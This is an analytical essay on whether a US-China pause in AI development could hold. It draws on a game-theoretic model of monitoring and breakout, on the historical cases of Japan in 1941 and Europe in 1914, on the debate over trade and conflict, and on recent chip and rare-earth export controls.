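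During a pause, people would want more chips to run existing models, and a government could later use those chips for research. AI Futures Project calls such idle capacity "dry tinder" and warns that AI could advance very fast once an agreement dissolved. Its *AI 2040* therefore proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar "compute overhang" under agreements that only verify what countries do, because the participants keep large numbers of unrestricted chips.

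Slowing only the follower's chip supply has a smaller effect, at least at first. In Gan's simulations, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. A leader that wants more time to respond might therefore gain more by guarding its algorithms than by withholding chips. This is less certain later in a pause, when the follower's growing stock of chips contributes more to its progress.

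Reshoring has the opposite effect because it makes the two countries more alike in compute. In the table below, the follower starts six months behind in every row, and relies less on diffusion and more on its own research as you read down. The first column converts the follower's research capacity into chips, using Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles research speed.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Opening window (months) | Last month the pause holds |
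|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 14 | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0% | 6.0 | cannot start |
| 1 | 0% | 4.4 | cannot start |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At the baseline price, neither country would agree to pay for that much. The last row leaves out diffusion, and a follower that also learned from the leader's algorithms would catch up even sooner. If monitoring were half the price, the two countries could start an agreement, but Gan's formula for this case implies that it would fail in about month 5.

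The top row treats the follower's own research as equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute could do. That seems too low given Rhodium Group's estimates, which put American compute at only 7 to 12 times China's in 2027. If Chinese researchers use chips about as well as Americans do, China belongs between the second and third rows, where a pause holds for between three and eight months. The baseline may therefore be too optimistic about how long a pause would hold. But the American lead could also be longer than six months, and a longer lead makes up for a smaller advantage in chips. Without diffusion, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute must be at least 4.9 months behind for a pause to start, and a follower with equal compute must be 11.6 months behind.

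Reshoring would probably make monitoring more expensive as well, because inspectors in third countries would see fewer of China's chips.

One advantage of greater equality is that it can make the weaker state more willing to pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between a moratorium on superintelligence and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that racing to pre-empt the other side is the dominant pattern near parity, which fits Gan's shorter windows. But their formulas also show that a follower far behind has little to lose by racing. Suppose the winner takes everything and the stronger side usually wins. At parity, either state will join a mutual moratorium if it considers losing control of AI at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If the leader would win 88% of the time when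 both made the same choice, the follower's threshold rises to 3.6 times.

Gan finds something similar when changing how the two countries divide strategic control. If the leader expects 55% of control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from the pause, which then lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. Keeping a follower short of chips therefore gives the leader more time to respond, but may give the follower less reason to stay in the pause. The model doesn't connect these two effects, so it can't show which is larger. If China were more self-sufficient, it might be more willing to sign a pause but also harder to hold to it.

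### Assumptions behind the dates

Nobody has measured what strategic control is worth to Washington or Beijing. The month 18.9 figure depends on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose as illustrations. The claim that growing compute shortens the window is more robust, because it requires only that research goes faster with more chips and that the pause doesn't stop countries from installing them.

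The model also treats a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top experts in every field. If all that matters is building such AI first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The model fits better if leaders think a temporary advantage could be used at once, for example in a cyberattack.

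This partly explains why supporters of Plan A expect much more time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), inspectors could track about 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The follower in Gan's model only has to catch up with a paused rival. It can also use its whole national programme, which would be hard to hide from auditors in every large data centre. If those auditors do their job, a secret breakout would probably take longer than the 12-month window. The window is still relevant to an open breakout, in which a government expels the inspectors and uses everything it has.

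Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, although the leader's stock of chips is growing too. If that response time also shrinks, and a breakout by the leader becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause lasts until month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

In the model, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how much the countries spend on inspectors. A country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since pausing would give it at best a late start. Monitoring can make a pause possible, but each government must still expect the other to comply. The model also assumes that every discovery of cheating is true and public, so there are no false alarms. It counts spending on monitoring but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn. It includes only two countries and doesn't cover what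 a supplier such as the Netherlands or Taiwan would do.

### Adding a cut-off to the payoffs

The following illustration, which is not in Gan's paper, keeps the same payoffs and adds a loss of 0.3, a fifth of the value of cooperation, for a country cut off from foreign supplies. The loss is the same for both countries, but its effect depends on when each expects to suffer it.

| When a country expects a cut-off | Changed values | Critical window (months) | How long the pause holds |
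|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 6.9 | month 18.9 |
| After a successful breakout | *T* = 2.9 | 4.3 | past month 31 |
| In a race | *R* = 0.7 | 4.9 | about month 28 |
| While complying | *C* = 2.2 | 13.6 | cannot start |
| After a successful breakout and while complying | *T* = 2.9, *C* = 2.2 | 10.3 | just before month 6 |

If suppliers cut a country off only after a successful breakout, the gain from cheating falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the pause can last for most of its 36 months. A penalty of more than 0.7 would remove the temptation to cheat and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But a country that had gained a decisive lead in AI might soon be able to replace its suppliers or force them to keep selling, so the penalty would be smallest for the most valuable breakouts.

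If a race would destroy trade, the loss helps for a different reason, because it makes racing less attractive. The pause is then worth 1.8 more than a race instead of 1.5, so both countries will pay for more monitoring. A country caught cheating also ends up in a race without trade. Neither government has to make a threat for this to work, as long as both expect trade to collapse once they are racing.

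A cut-off does the most damage when countries fear it even if they keep their promises. In that case, the same loss of 0.3 raises the gain from cheating to 1.0 and makes each country less willing to pay for inspectors. The critical window nearly doubles, to 13.6 months. At the start, the follower needs only 12 months to catch up, which is shorter than that window, so a pause that would otherwise have lasted a year and a half never begins.

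The last row describes a supplier that cuts off countries whether or not they cheat. Although its threat is fully credible, the pause is much shorter than it would be with no threat. If a country is sure that a successful breakout would bring a cut-off, the threat lengthens the pause only when the country puts its chance of being cut off while complying below about one half.

Some countries may expect to lose their supplies whatever they do. All four values then fall by 0.3, so the differences between them stay the same and the critical window is again 6.9 months. A Chinese government that expects American chip controls to continue with or without a pause is roughly in this position.

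Dependence is also unequal, so a threat may reach only one country. In the main example this hardly matters, because the pause ends when the follower is tempted to cheat, and threatening the follower alone works as well as threatening both countries. It matters a great deal if the window for responding to a breakout by the leader also shrinks. The pause then ends at month 12.4 because the leader is tempted to cheat, and no threat against the follower changes that date.

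Trade can also undermine the pause by becoming too valuable to risk. The pause depends on the compliant country restarting its own programme when inspectors find a breakout, which it will do only if racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). If racing would lose it trade worth more than 0.4, and waiting would keep that trade, it would do better to wait. As the expected loss approaches 0.4, the critical window falls to about 4.5 months and the pause looks most secure. Once the loss exceeds 0.4, the rival can predict that the compliant country won't restart, so no amount of monitoring will deter a breakout.

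Fear of the race itself can have the same effect. When Gan uses the underlying scenario's risks instead of the assumed ones, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a breakout. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. By month 10.4, the growth of compute has made the pause too expensive to monitor.

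## What history shows about states that feared being cut off

The payoffs in Gan's model are assumptions, but history can show what governments did when they feared losing foreign supplies. Scholars most often cite Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after losing its American oil, and Europe in 1914, when Germany went to war with Britain and Russia, two of its main trading partners. Because both ended in war, they can show how fear of being cut off leads to disaster, but not how often it does.

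### Japan, 1940–41

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States, its main oil supplier, wanted it to leave. Record (2009) reports in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that Japan imported 90% of its oil and that 75–80% of those imports came from the United States, which produced nearly two-thirds of the world's oil. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3%, but that was enough to replace Japan's American imports. The United States withheld other goods from Japan before it stopped selling it oil.

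| Date | American measure |
|---|---|
| January 1940 | End of the 1911 trade treaty, after six months' notice |
| July 1940 | Ban on aviation petrol, some lubricants, and some grades of steel and scrap iron |
| September 1940 | Ban on all scrap iron |
| December 1940 | Ban on iron ore, steel and steel products |
| January 1941 | Ban on copper, brass, bronze, zinc, nickel and potash |
| July 1941 | Freeze on Japanese assets, which in practice ended all trade, including oil |

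The early bans hurt Japanese industry. The United States had supplied 80% of Japan's copper, and Japanese steel mills ran well below capacity without American scrap. Japan did not attack yet, but it signed a military alliance with Germany and Italy in September 1940 and began training troops for the tropics that December. In July 1941 its forces occupied southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oilfields, and President Roosevelt responded with the asset freeze.

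Roosevelt planned to make Japanese buyers get permits to spend their frozen dollars, rather than impose a total embargo. He told a cabinet colleague that this put a "noose around Japan's neck" which he could jerk now and then. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury Secretary, refused every permit request. Roosevelt found out in August and, for reasons that remain unclear, let the refusals stand. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

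Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy since the First World War. If Record is right, restricting chip sales in small steps carries a similar risk, because officials who favour a harsher policy can turn a licence requirement into a ban by not issuing licences.

Japan's oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at the normal rate of use, and less in a war. On 6 September, Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the Planning Board, told a conference before the Emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July even with strict limits on civilian use. Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, warned two months later, "Two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use." But the same figures could also support an argument against war. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*,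 Admiral Osami Nagano told the Emperor that the navy had enough oil for a year and a half of war. He doubted that it could win a sweeping victory in that time, and advised dropping the alliance with Germany and reaching an agreement with Washington.

Japan set deadlines for its 1941 negotiations with the United States because its oil stocks were falling. On 6 September its leaders agreed to have the country ready for war within about six weeks while talks continued. The service chiefs then asked for a decision by 15 October, because oil was running down and the best season for operations was approaching. Tojo's government set a new deadline of 25 November and later moved it to the 29th. Its last offer asked the United States to resume trade and supply oil. The fleet sailed for Pearl Harbor on 26 November, with a plan to suspend the attack if the talks succeeded. The government made its final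 decision for war on 1 December.

Washington would restore trade only if Japan left both Indochina and China, and Japanese leaders feared that it would next demand that Japan give up Manchuria and Korea. Record thinks that no great power would have accepted such terms. The same fear of further demands would weaken any American offer to ease chip controls in return for a pause.

The embargo explains the timing of the war better than it explains Japan's ambitions. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debate Copeland's theory that states become more willing to fight when they expect to lose trade. Fordham points out that assassinations helped produce an uncompromising group of Japanese leaders who,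 to keep Japan a great power, would risk a war they thought they would probably lose. A different cabinet with the same oil figures might have taken Nagano's advice.

American trade pressure had worked on Japan once before. In 1918 the United States used trade as leverage to press Japan to reduce its forces in Siberia. About 95% of Japan's silk exports went to the United States, and Japan needed the dollars to repay foreign loans. Lehmann reports that Japan began withdrawing troops and cited American intentions as one reason, though the last troops didn't leave the Siberian mainland until 1922. The demand was much smaller than the one in 1941, and Japan could meet it without giving up its empire.

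Lehmann also describes a period when the United States tried to reassure Japan. American oil deliveries fell in late 1920 and 1921, and the Dutch worried that Japan would turn to their colony for oil. Washington then tried to be a dependable supplier, partly so that the Dutch would let American companies into the East Indies. American officials therefore understood the danger of a cut-off twenty years before they imposed one. In October 1940, Roosevelt said that stopping the oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies.

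### Europe, 1914

European economies were closely connected before the First World War. *Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) cites estimates that foreign trade equalled 38% of national product in Germany, 52% in Britain and 54% in France. In 1913 Russia did 45% of its trade with Germany, and Germany did 13% of its trade with Russia. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* adds that Berlin relied almost as much on British coal as on coal from Silesia, and that six German factories in Russia made 80% of Russia's chemicals.

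Germany grew rich from this trade and became more exposed to losing it. During a stand-off over Morocco in 1911, French investors withdrew capital, putting pressure on German markets, and Germany backed down. It responded partly by expanding its army. British planners were studying how to use naval and financial power to destroy the German economy in a future war, and Germany and Russia were raising tariffs against each other. German leaders therefore had reasons to fear both a blockade and the loss of markets. Britain did blockade Germany once the war began.

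Mulligan (2026), in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, argues that interdependence restrained the great powers for decades and then helped undo the peace. Leaders feared losing supplies and markets, which helps explain why the great powers avoided war with one another for over forty years after 1871. But Britain and France were better than their rivals at using loans and trade to get their way. Between autumn 1911 and spring 1914, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia turned to military build-ups, colonial wars and ultimatums to make up for their economic weakness, and other states responded with their own military measures. None of these leaders wanted a general war. Mulligan and Levy, in *Rethinking Power Politics in an Interdependent World, 1871–1914*, also see the danger growing after 1911. Defensive stockpiling of chips could undo a pause in the same gradual way.

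Gartzke and Lupu argue that trade could make war less likely even though trading partners went to war in 1914. One war shows only that trade doesn't guarantee peace, so they also look at crises from 1871 to 1913. Britain, France, Germany and Russia traded heavily with one another and generally settled their crises peacefully, while crises among the less connected states of eastern Europe often led to war. In 1913, the average pair of countries in the western group, including Russia, did 10.3% of their trade with each other, compared with 5% in the east.

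The fighting in 1914 also began in the less connected part of Europe, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Austria-Hungary's trade was only 16% of its national output. After earlier crises, Germany and Russia had reasons to show firmer support for these weaker allies. Gartzke and Lupu conclude that the alliances gave control of foreign policy to the states with the least to lose economically. Something similar could happen to a US-Chinese pause if a crisis over Taiwan or Korea drew in both governments.

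Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they have found a correlation. They don't show that worries about trade changed leaders' minds in particular crises, and low trade may itself be a result of hostility. In 1906, for example, Austria-Hungary closed its border to Serbian livestock. Serbia found other buyers, and partly as a result, Austria-Hungary had less economic leverage over it by 1914.

### Copeland's forty cases

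Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war involving great powers between 1790 and 1991. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate* reports that he found economic interdependence had a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them. He thinks the evidence supports his own theory in 86.7% of the relevant cases, which would be 26 of the 30. Morelli and Sonno report that, by his count, realist theory fits about a third of those 30 cases and liberal theory about a tenth.

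These totals depend on how Copeland divides up history. Fordham notes that Copeland splits the Cold War into 11 periods but treats the Napoleonic Wars as one. If the Cold War also counted as one period, he would have 30 cases instead of 40. Fordham also finds no definition of a great power in the book, which counts China as one in the Opium War of 1839–42 but not in the Korean War. Copeland gives no rules for judging how strongly trade mattered, and he covers some wars in a few sentences.

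Expectations are even harder to measure. Patrick Shea, another reviewer, objects that the book's statistical studies mostly use current trade, although the theory is about the trade leaders expect. Shea also asks whether leaders care about losses one year ahead or a hundred. Copeland replies that nobody can survey leaders who are dead or would refuse an interview, so he relies on what they wrote at the time and treats high tariffs as a rough sign of pessimism. Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, praises the book's historical research but thinks it leaves open important questions about how to develop and test the theory.

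Like Monteiro and Debs, Gartzke (2017) objects in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War* that Copeland doesn't explain where leaders' expectations come from. He also suspects that Copeland may have cause and effect reversed, because states that expect to fight each other tend to trade less. Pessimism about trade could then be a result of the conflict.

Shea thinks Japan fits the theory poorly, because if fear of future losses caused the war, Japan should have attacked before the oil stopped. Copeland answers that Japan first tried three rounds of diplomacy and moved definitively towards war only in late November. Copeland's argument seems stronger. Japan still had up to two years of oil when the sales ended, so most of the damage lay ahead.

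They also disagree about how long the harm from a cut-off lasts. In Copeland's example, trade raises a country's output from 100 to 110, and losing the trade lowers it to 85. Shea points out that the country can adapt and get back to 100. Copeland replies that this doesn't help much if adapting takes five years and the country's rivals have reached 120 or 130 by then. His reply is weaker in the case of an AI pause, because the pause keeps the rival's models from advancing.

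Copeland's theory also implies that better trade prospects should make a rival more cooperative, and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s is his best-known example. According to Responsible Statecraft, he sees the lifting of American sanctions as crucial in helping Mikhail Gorbachev to end the Cold War. The dates suggest that it played a smaller role, because Gorbachev made major concessions before President George H. W. Bush offered to work towards a trade agreement in December 1989. Gorbachev had signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and announced large troop cuts a year later. The two leaders signed a trade agreement in June 1990.

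Gorbachev may have made concessions in the hope of trade that came later, which would fit the theory. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, and he had his own reasons for wanting to spend less on arms. The case is better evidence that trade can help a leader who already wants to cooperate than that trade can persuade one who doesn't.

### Why the statistics disagree

Statistical studies include countries that stayed at peace, which Copeland's survey mostly leaves out. They usually count militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, and compare pairs of countries that trade a lot with pairs that trade little. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) studied 1950 to 1985 and found fewer disputes between countries that depended more on each other. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied 1870 to 1938 and found that closer trade ties were associated with more conflict.

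Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure dependence. Oneal and Russett divide the trade between two countries by national output, while Barbieri divides it by a country's total trade. The two measures can rank the same countries in opposite orders.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National output | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Total foreign trade | $100 billion | $800 billion |
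| Trade with a rival | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| Trade with the rival as a share of output | 4% | 8% |
| Trade with the rival as a share of total trade | 40% | 10% |

By Oneal and Russett's measure, state B is twice as dependent on its rival as state A is, but by Barbieri's, A is four times as dependent as B. The sizes of the effects they report are therefore not directly comparable, and the debate has mostly been about whether trade reduces conflict at all.

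Barbieri also looks at how equal the dependence is. Salience is the square root of the product of the two countries' trade shares, symmetry is 1 minus the difference between the shares, and interdependence is salience times symmetry. For Germany and Russia in 1913, with shares of 13% and 45%, salience was 0.24, symmetry 0.68 and interdependence 0.16. Morelli and Sonno report that Barbieri found conflict less likely between more symmetrical pairs, and more likely where salience and interdependence were high. The symmetry finding is discouraging for a pause that relies on the lopsided trade in chips.

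Both studies have serious weaknesses. Oneal and Russett may partly be measuring the effect of peace on trade. In the period they studied, the US government worked hard to stop Western companies from trading with the Soviet Union, so some countries traded little because they were already enemies. Barbieri's measure can make a country look heavily dependent on a partner even if the country trades so little that losing the partner would hardly matter, as with country A.

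Gartzke and Lupu list later studies that add to the doubts. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) found stronger evidence that conflict affects trade than that trade affects conflict. Michael Ward, Randolph Siverson and Xun Cao (2007) found no relationship between trade and conflict after allowing for geography and links between disputes. War may also disrupt trade less than either side of the debate assumes. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examined seven pairs of countries since 1870 and found that war had no significant effect on trade in most cases.

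Using data from 1950 to 2000, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world, apparently because they could more easily replace a lost partner. Both effects weakened with distance. If this is right, new mineral suppliers for the United States and new customers for China would make it easier for each to break with the other.

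The study measures trade four years before a possible dispute, so that an approaching conflict is less likely to distort the figures. It also controls for factors such as alliances, language and earlier wars. Its main weakness is that governments and companies may expect a dispute more than four years ahead and reduce their trade before it is measured.

Morelli and Sonno repeated the analysis with a single measure, two countries' imports from each other as a share of their combined imports. Among neighbouring countries the coefficient was −0.265. Assuming the measure is in logarithms, as in the original study, doubling the share would reduce the odds of a dispute by about 17%. This effect is modest and also weakens with distance, so it offers little reassurance about two countries on opposite sides of the Pacific.

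Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco found in 2003 that trade's effect on conflict can disappear or reverse depending on how democratic the countries are. Averages from pairs of democracies may therefore be a poor guide to the United States and China.

### What carries over to a pause

All of these studies are about military conflict, but a pause can fail without any fighting. Gartzke calculates that since the Second World War, fewer than 4% of pairs of countries have traded enough that losing the trade would add much to the cost of a war. But lost trade could make up most of the penalty for a secret training project, so trade might deter such a project better than it deters war, provided someone would discover it.

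Losing one essential input is also different from losing trade in general. Japan tolerated a year of bans on metals but went to war within five months of losing its oil. The sale of a few lithography machines would barely affect the results of studies based on total trade, even though the buyer might have no other source. The oil embargo is probably a better guide to a chip cut-off than those studies are.

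Even so, chips differ from oil in ways that should make a cut-off less urgent. A country that lost its supply could keep using the chips it already had, whereas oil is used up when burned, so it would have longer to find a solution. Japan could also hope to replace American oil by seizing the oilfields in the Dutch East Indies, but if China seized Taiwan's chip factories, it would still need foreign parts and engineers to keep them running. The nearest equivalent to the oil embargo would be to stop servicing chipmaking machines.

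Few of these cases involve an arms agreement. The naval treaties between the world wars may come closest, because Japan agreed in 1922 to limit its fleet in a treaty with the United States, which became its main oil supplier. Japan gave up the limits in 1936, when it was buying about 80% of its oil from the United States, so dependence did not keep it in the agreement. The loss of that oil can't have driven Japan out, because the embargo came five years later, but fear of a future cut-off may have played a part. Morton reports that in 1936 the government also adopted a programme of expansion to secure raw materials and make Japan self-sufficient.

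## What chip and mineral controls have done so far

Japan responded to the fear of losing foreign supplies by trying to become self-sufficient, and eventually by going to war. The United States and China have restricted each other's supplies since 2022 without fighting, so their dispute is a closer guide to how a cut-off would work during an AI pause. Their cut-offs have led to restraint, in the form of concessions to regain supplies, and more slowly to efforts to become self-sufficient.

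### From chips to magnets

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. A year later it lowered the performance limits, because Nvidia had designed slightly slower chips that fell just under the original limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces these rules to compute governance, the idea of controlling AI through the hardware it runs on. Researchers first proposed this to stop anyone from misusing AI, and American officials then aimed it at China. Chinese officials have therefore mainly seen hardware limits used against their own country, which won't help persuade them to accept a treaty that counts chips.

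China first responded by restricting minerals that the chip industry uses in small amounts. From August 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell gallium or germanium abroad. On 3 December 2024, a day after the American rule on memory and tools, Beijing banned sales of both metals and of antimony to the United States. Most observers took the ban as retaliation, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The ban did limited damage, partly because American buyers got antimony from Thailand and Mexico.

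The rare-earth controls hurt much more. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Carmakers keep only small stocks of magnets, and in May Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. The United States retaliated by stopping sales of chip-design software to China. By early July it had allowed sales to resume in return for faster mineral licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the magnet deal also covered the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip that the United States had blocked in April.

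A shortage of magnets changed American chip policy in about three months, while nearly three years of American chip controls won no comparable concession from China. This is probably because of how the goods are used. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, and its workers and their representatives notice, whereas a data centre without new chips keeps running. The demands also differed, since Beijing wanted relief from measures that Washington could easily reverse.

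The most dangerous exchange came that autumn. On 29 September, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half-owned by a listed firm, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October, Beijing added five more elements to its rare earth export controls and claimed authority over foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Sales for advanced chips, or for AI with possible military uses, would need case-by-case approval. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), Beijing also restricted some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software" from 1 November.

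### Nexperia

In the same weeks, a dispute broke out over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, many of which cost a few cents. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the American blacklist, so the rule of 29 September covered Nexperia too. The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying he feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

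On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of its finished products. Parts from a new supplier must be tested before they can go into a car, although carmakers had treated these parts as interchangeable. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. China began to grant exemptions for civilian customers after the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The company's European and Chinese halves remained in dispute, and the European side had already stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

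Nobody had listed diodes, which Nexperia makes, among the chokepoints of the chip trade. The dispute over the company began with an American rule on subsidiaries, involved a Dutch law from the early Cold War, and stopped some car production in North America within a month. A pause agreement could list the inputs the parties promise to keep supplying, but the Nexperia case suggests that any such list would miss some. It also suggests that a dispute unrelated to AI could harm a pause.

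### What each side gave up

Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Trump lowered tariffs, and Beijing promised to act against fentanyl precursors, resume buying soybeans and pause rare-earth controls (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The table shows the parts of the truce that matter most for supply chains.

| | Suspended for a year | Kept |
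|---|---|---|
| United States | The blacklist rule on subsidiaries; port fees on Chinese ships | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
| China | The October rare-earth rules; the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States; port fees on American ships | The April licences for seven rare earths; the ban on sales to American military users |

Washington needed magnets and other minerals, and Beijing wanted lower tariffs and relief for its blacklisted subsidiaries. Each government mostly traded away its newest measures, which were a month-old American rule on subsidiaries and three-week-old Chinese rules on rare earths. The chip controls of 2022 and the April licences stayed in place. A government that expects to bargain this way has a reason to impose new restrictions just to trade them away later. During a pause, the other side would see those restrictions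 as punishment for something it had not done.

The truce limited trade measures, but neither side agreed to any limit on AI. So far, then, no cut-off has led to an agreement to slow AI development. The truce does show that both governments will give up trade measures, at least for a while, when the other can hurt them quickly.

### Reopening the chip trade

The return of Nvidia's H200 to the Chinese market tested whether lifting a control undoes its effects. The Commerce Department set the terms on 13 January 2026, according to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). It would review licence applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent sales to American users, and the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could charge a 25% tariff. Buyers had to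 identify their remote users and block unauthorised ones.

The policy could have allowed large sales. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers sales of three million, which would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029.

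Beijing limited purchases of the foreign chips available to Chinese companies. Tang and Tran report that officials told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and allowed some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. By November, few orders were arriving, according to Bessent. These limits put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

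American supporters of the sales had hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran find no sign that the policy changed China's push for self-sufficiency, and think China may use imports as a stopgap while its domestic output grows. Apparently, a supplier that has cut off a customer can resume sales without making the customer dependent again. That weakens the proposal in Belfield's plan to lift chip controls gradually as a reward for keeping to an agreement.

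The H200 licences are also a small trial of supplying chips on conditions, as a pause treaty might. Tang and Tran think the conditions will be very hard to audit once the chips are in China, because buyers can redirect them after import or hide behind shell companies. Stricter monitoring raises Chinese fears of espionage and gives companies there another reason to use domestic hardware. Controls meant to manage risk may therefore shorten the period of Chinese dependence on foreign chips that makes them effective.

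### What China has built

Chinese chipmakers first responded to the controls by buying the equipment they still could. The Netherlands did not extend its own controls to the relevant deep ultraviolet (DUV) and inspection tools until September 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled equipment before then. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese companies accounted for 70% of ASML's 2024 sales of immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

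The American Enterprise Institute's figures allow a rough estimate of what that stock can produce. China probably bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. Each could in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year, for a total of 216 million. A seven-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and repeating the dozen most critical ones two to four times brings the total to about 90 to 120 exposures per wafer. The 90 machines could therefore print around two million wafers a year if they never stopped and made nothing else.

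Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that go into its Ascend AI chips. If each wafer holds 60 dies and only one in five works, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, less than 7% of that theoretical capacity. The lithography machines are slower in practice and mostly print ordinary chips, but a shortage of them is probably not what limits Huawei's output this year.

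Quality and cost are more serious limits. SMIC is developing a five-nanometre process on DUV machines. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that the process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips work. At that 20% yield, each working SMIC chip would cost more than four times as much as TSMC's, if the extra cost applies to each wafer and 60% of TSMC's chips work. A government that fears a supply cut-off may accept that price, but a company free to choose its supplier would not.

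Chinese factories also haven't yet shown that they can supply Huawei on their own. Most of the 800,000 or so Ascend chips Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 contained silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions stopped the supply. As that stock runs out, 2026 and 2027 will be a better test of domestic production.

China has started to make its own immersion lithography machines. The Straits Times reported in July 2026, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was leading production. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the rate of five a year with ASML's 130. The machines still needed testing, and JP Morgan analysts doubted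 that a handful of them showed readiness for mass production, which requires reliable results over thousands of wafers.

Even a few mediocre Chinese machines would weaken a threat to stop servicing foreign ones. ASML's immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff, so a service ban could start to hurt Chinese chipmakers within half a year. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need more than four years to replace the 90 that China bought in 2024 alone, assuming its machines worked equally well. James reports that Chinese toolmakers outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, which carve and add layers on the wafer. But KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so the comparison makes the Chinese toolmakers look stronger than they are.

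Chinese EUV lithography remains much further off. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt light source that it said had 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026) estimates in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use light sources of around 500 watts. If speed depended only on the source's power, a machine with the Chinese source would take more than 30 times as long to expose a wafer.

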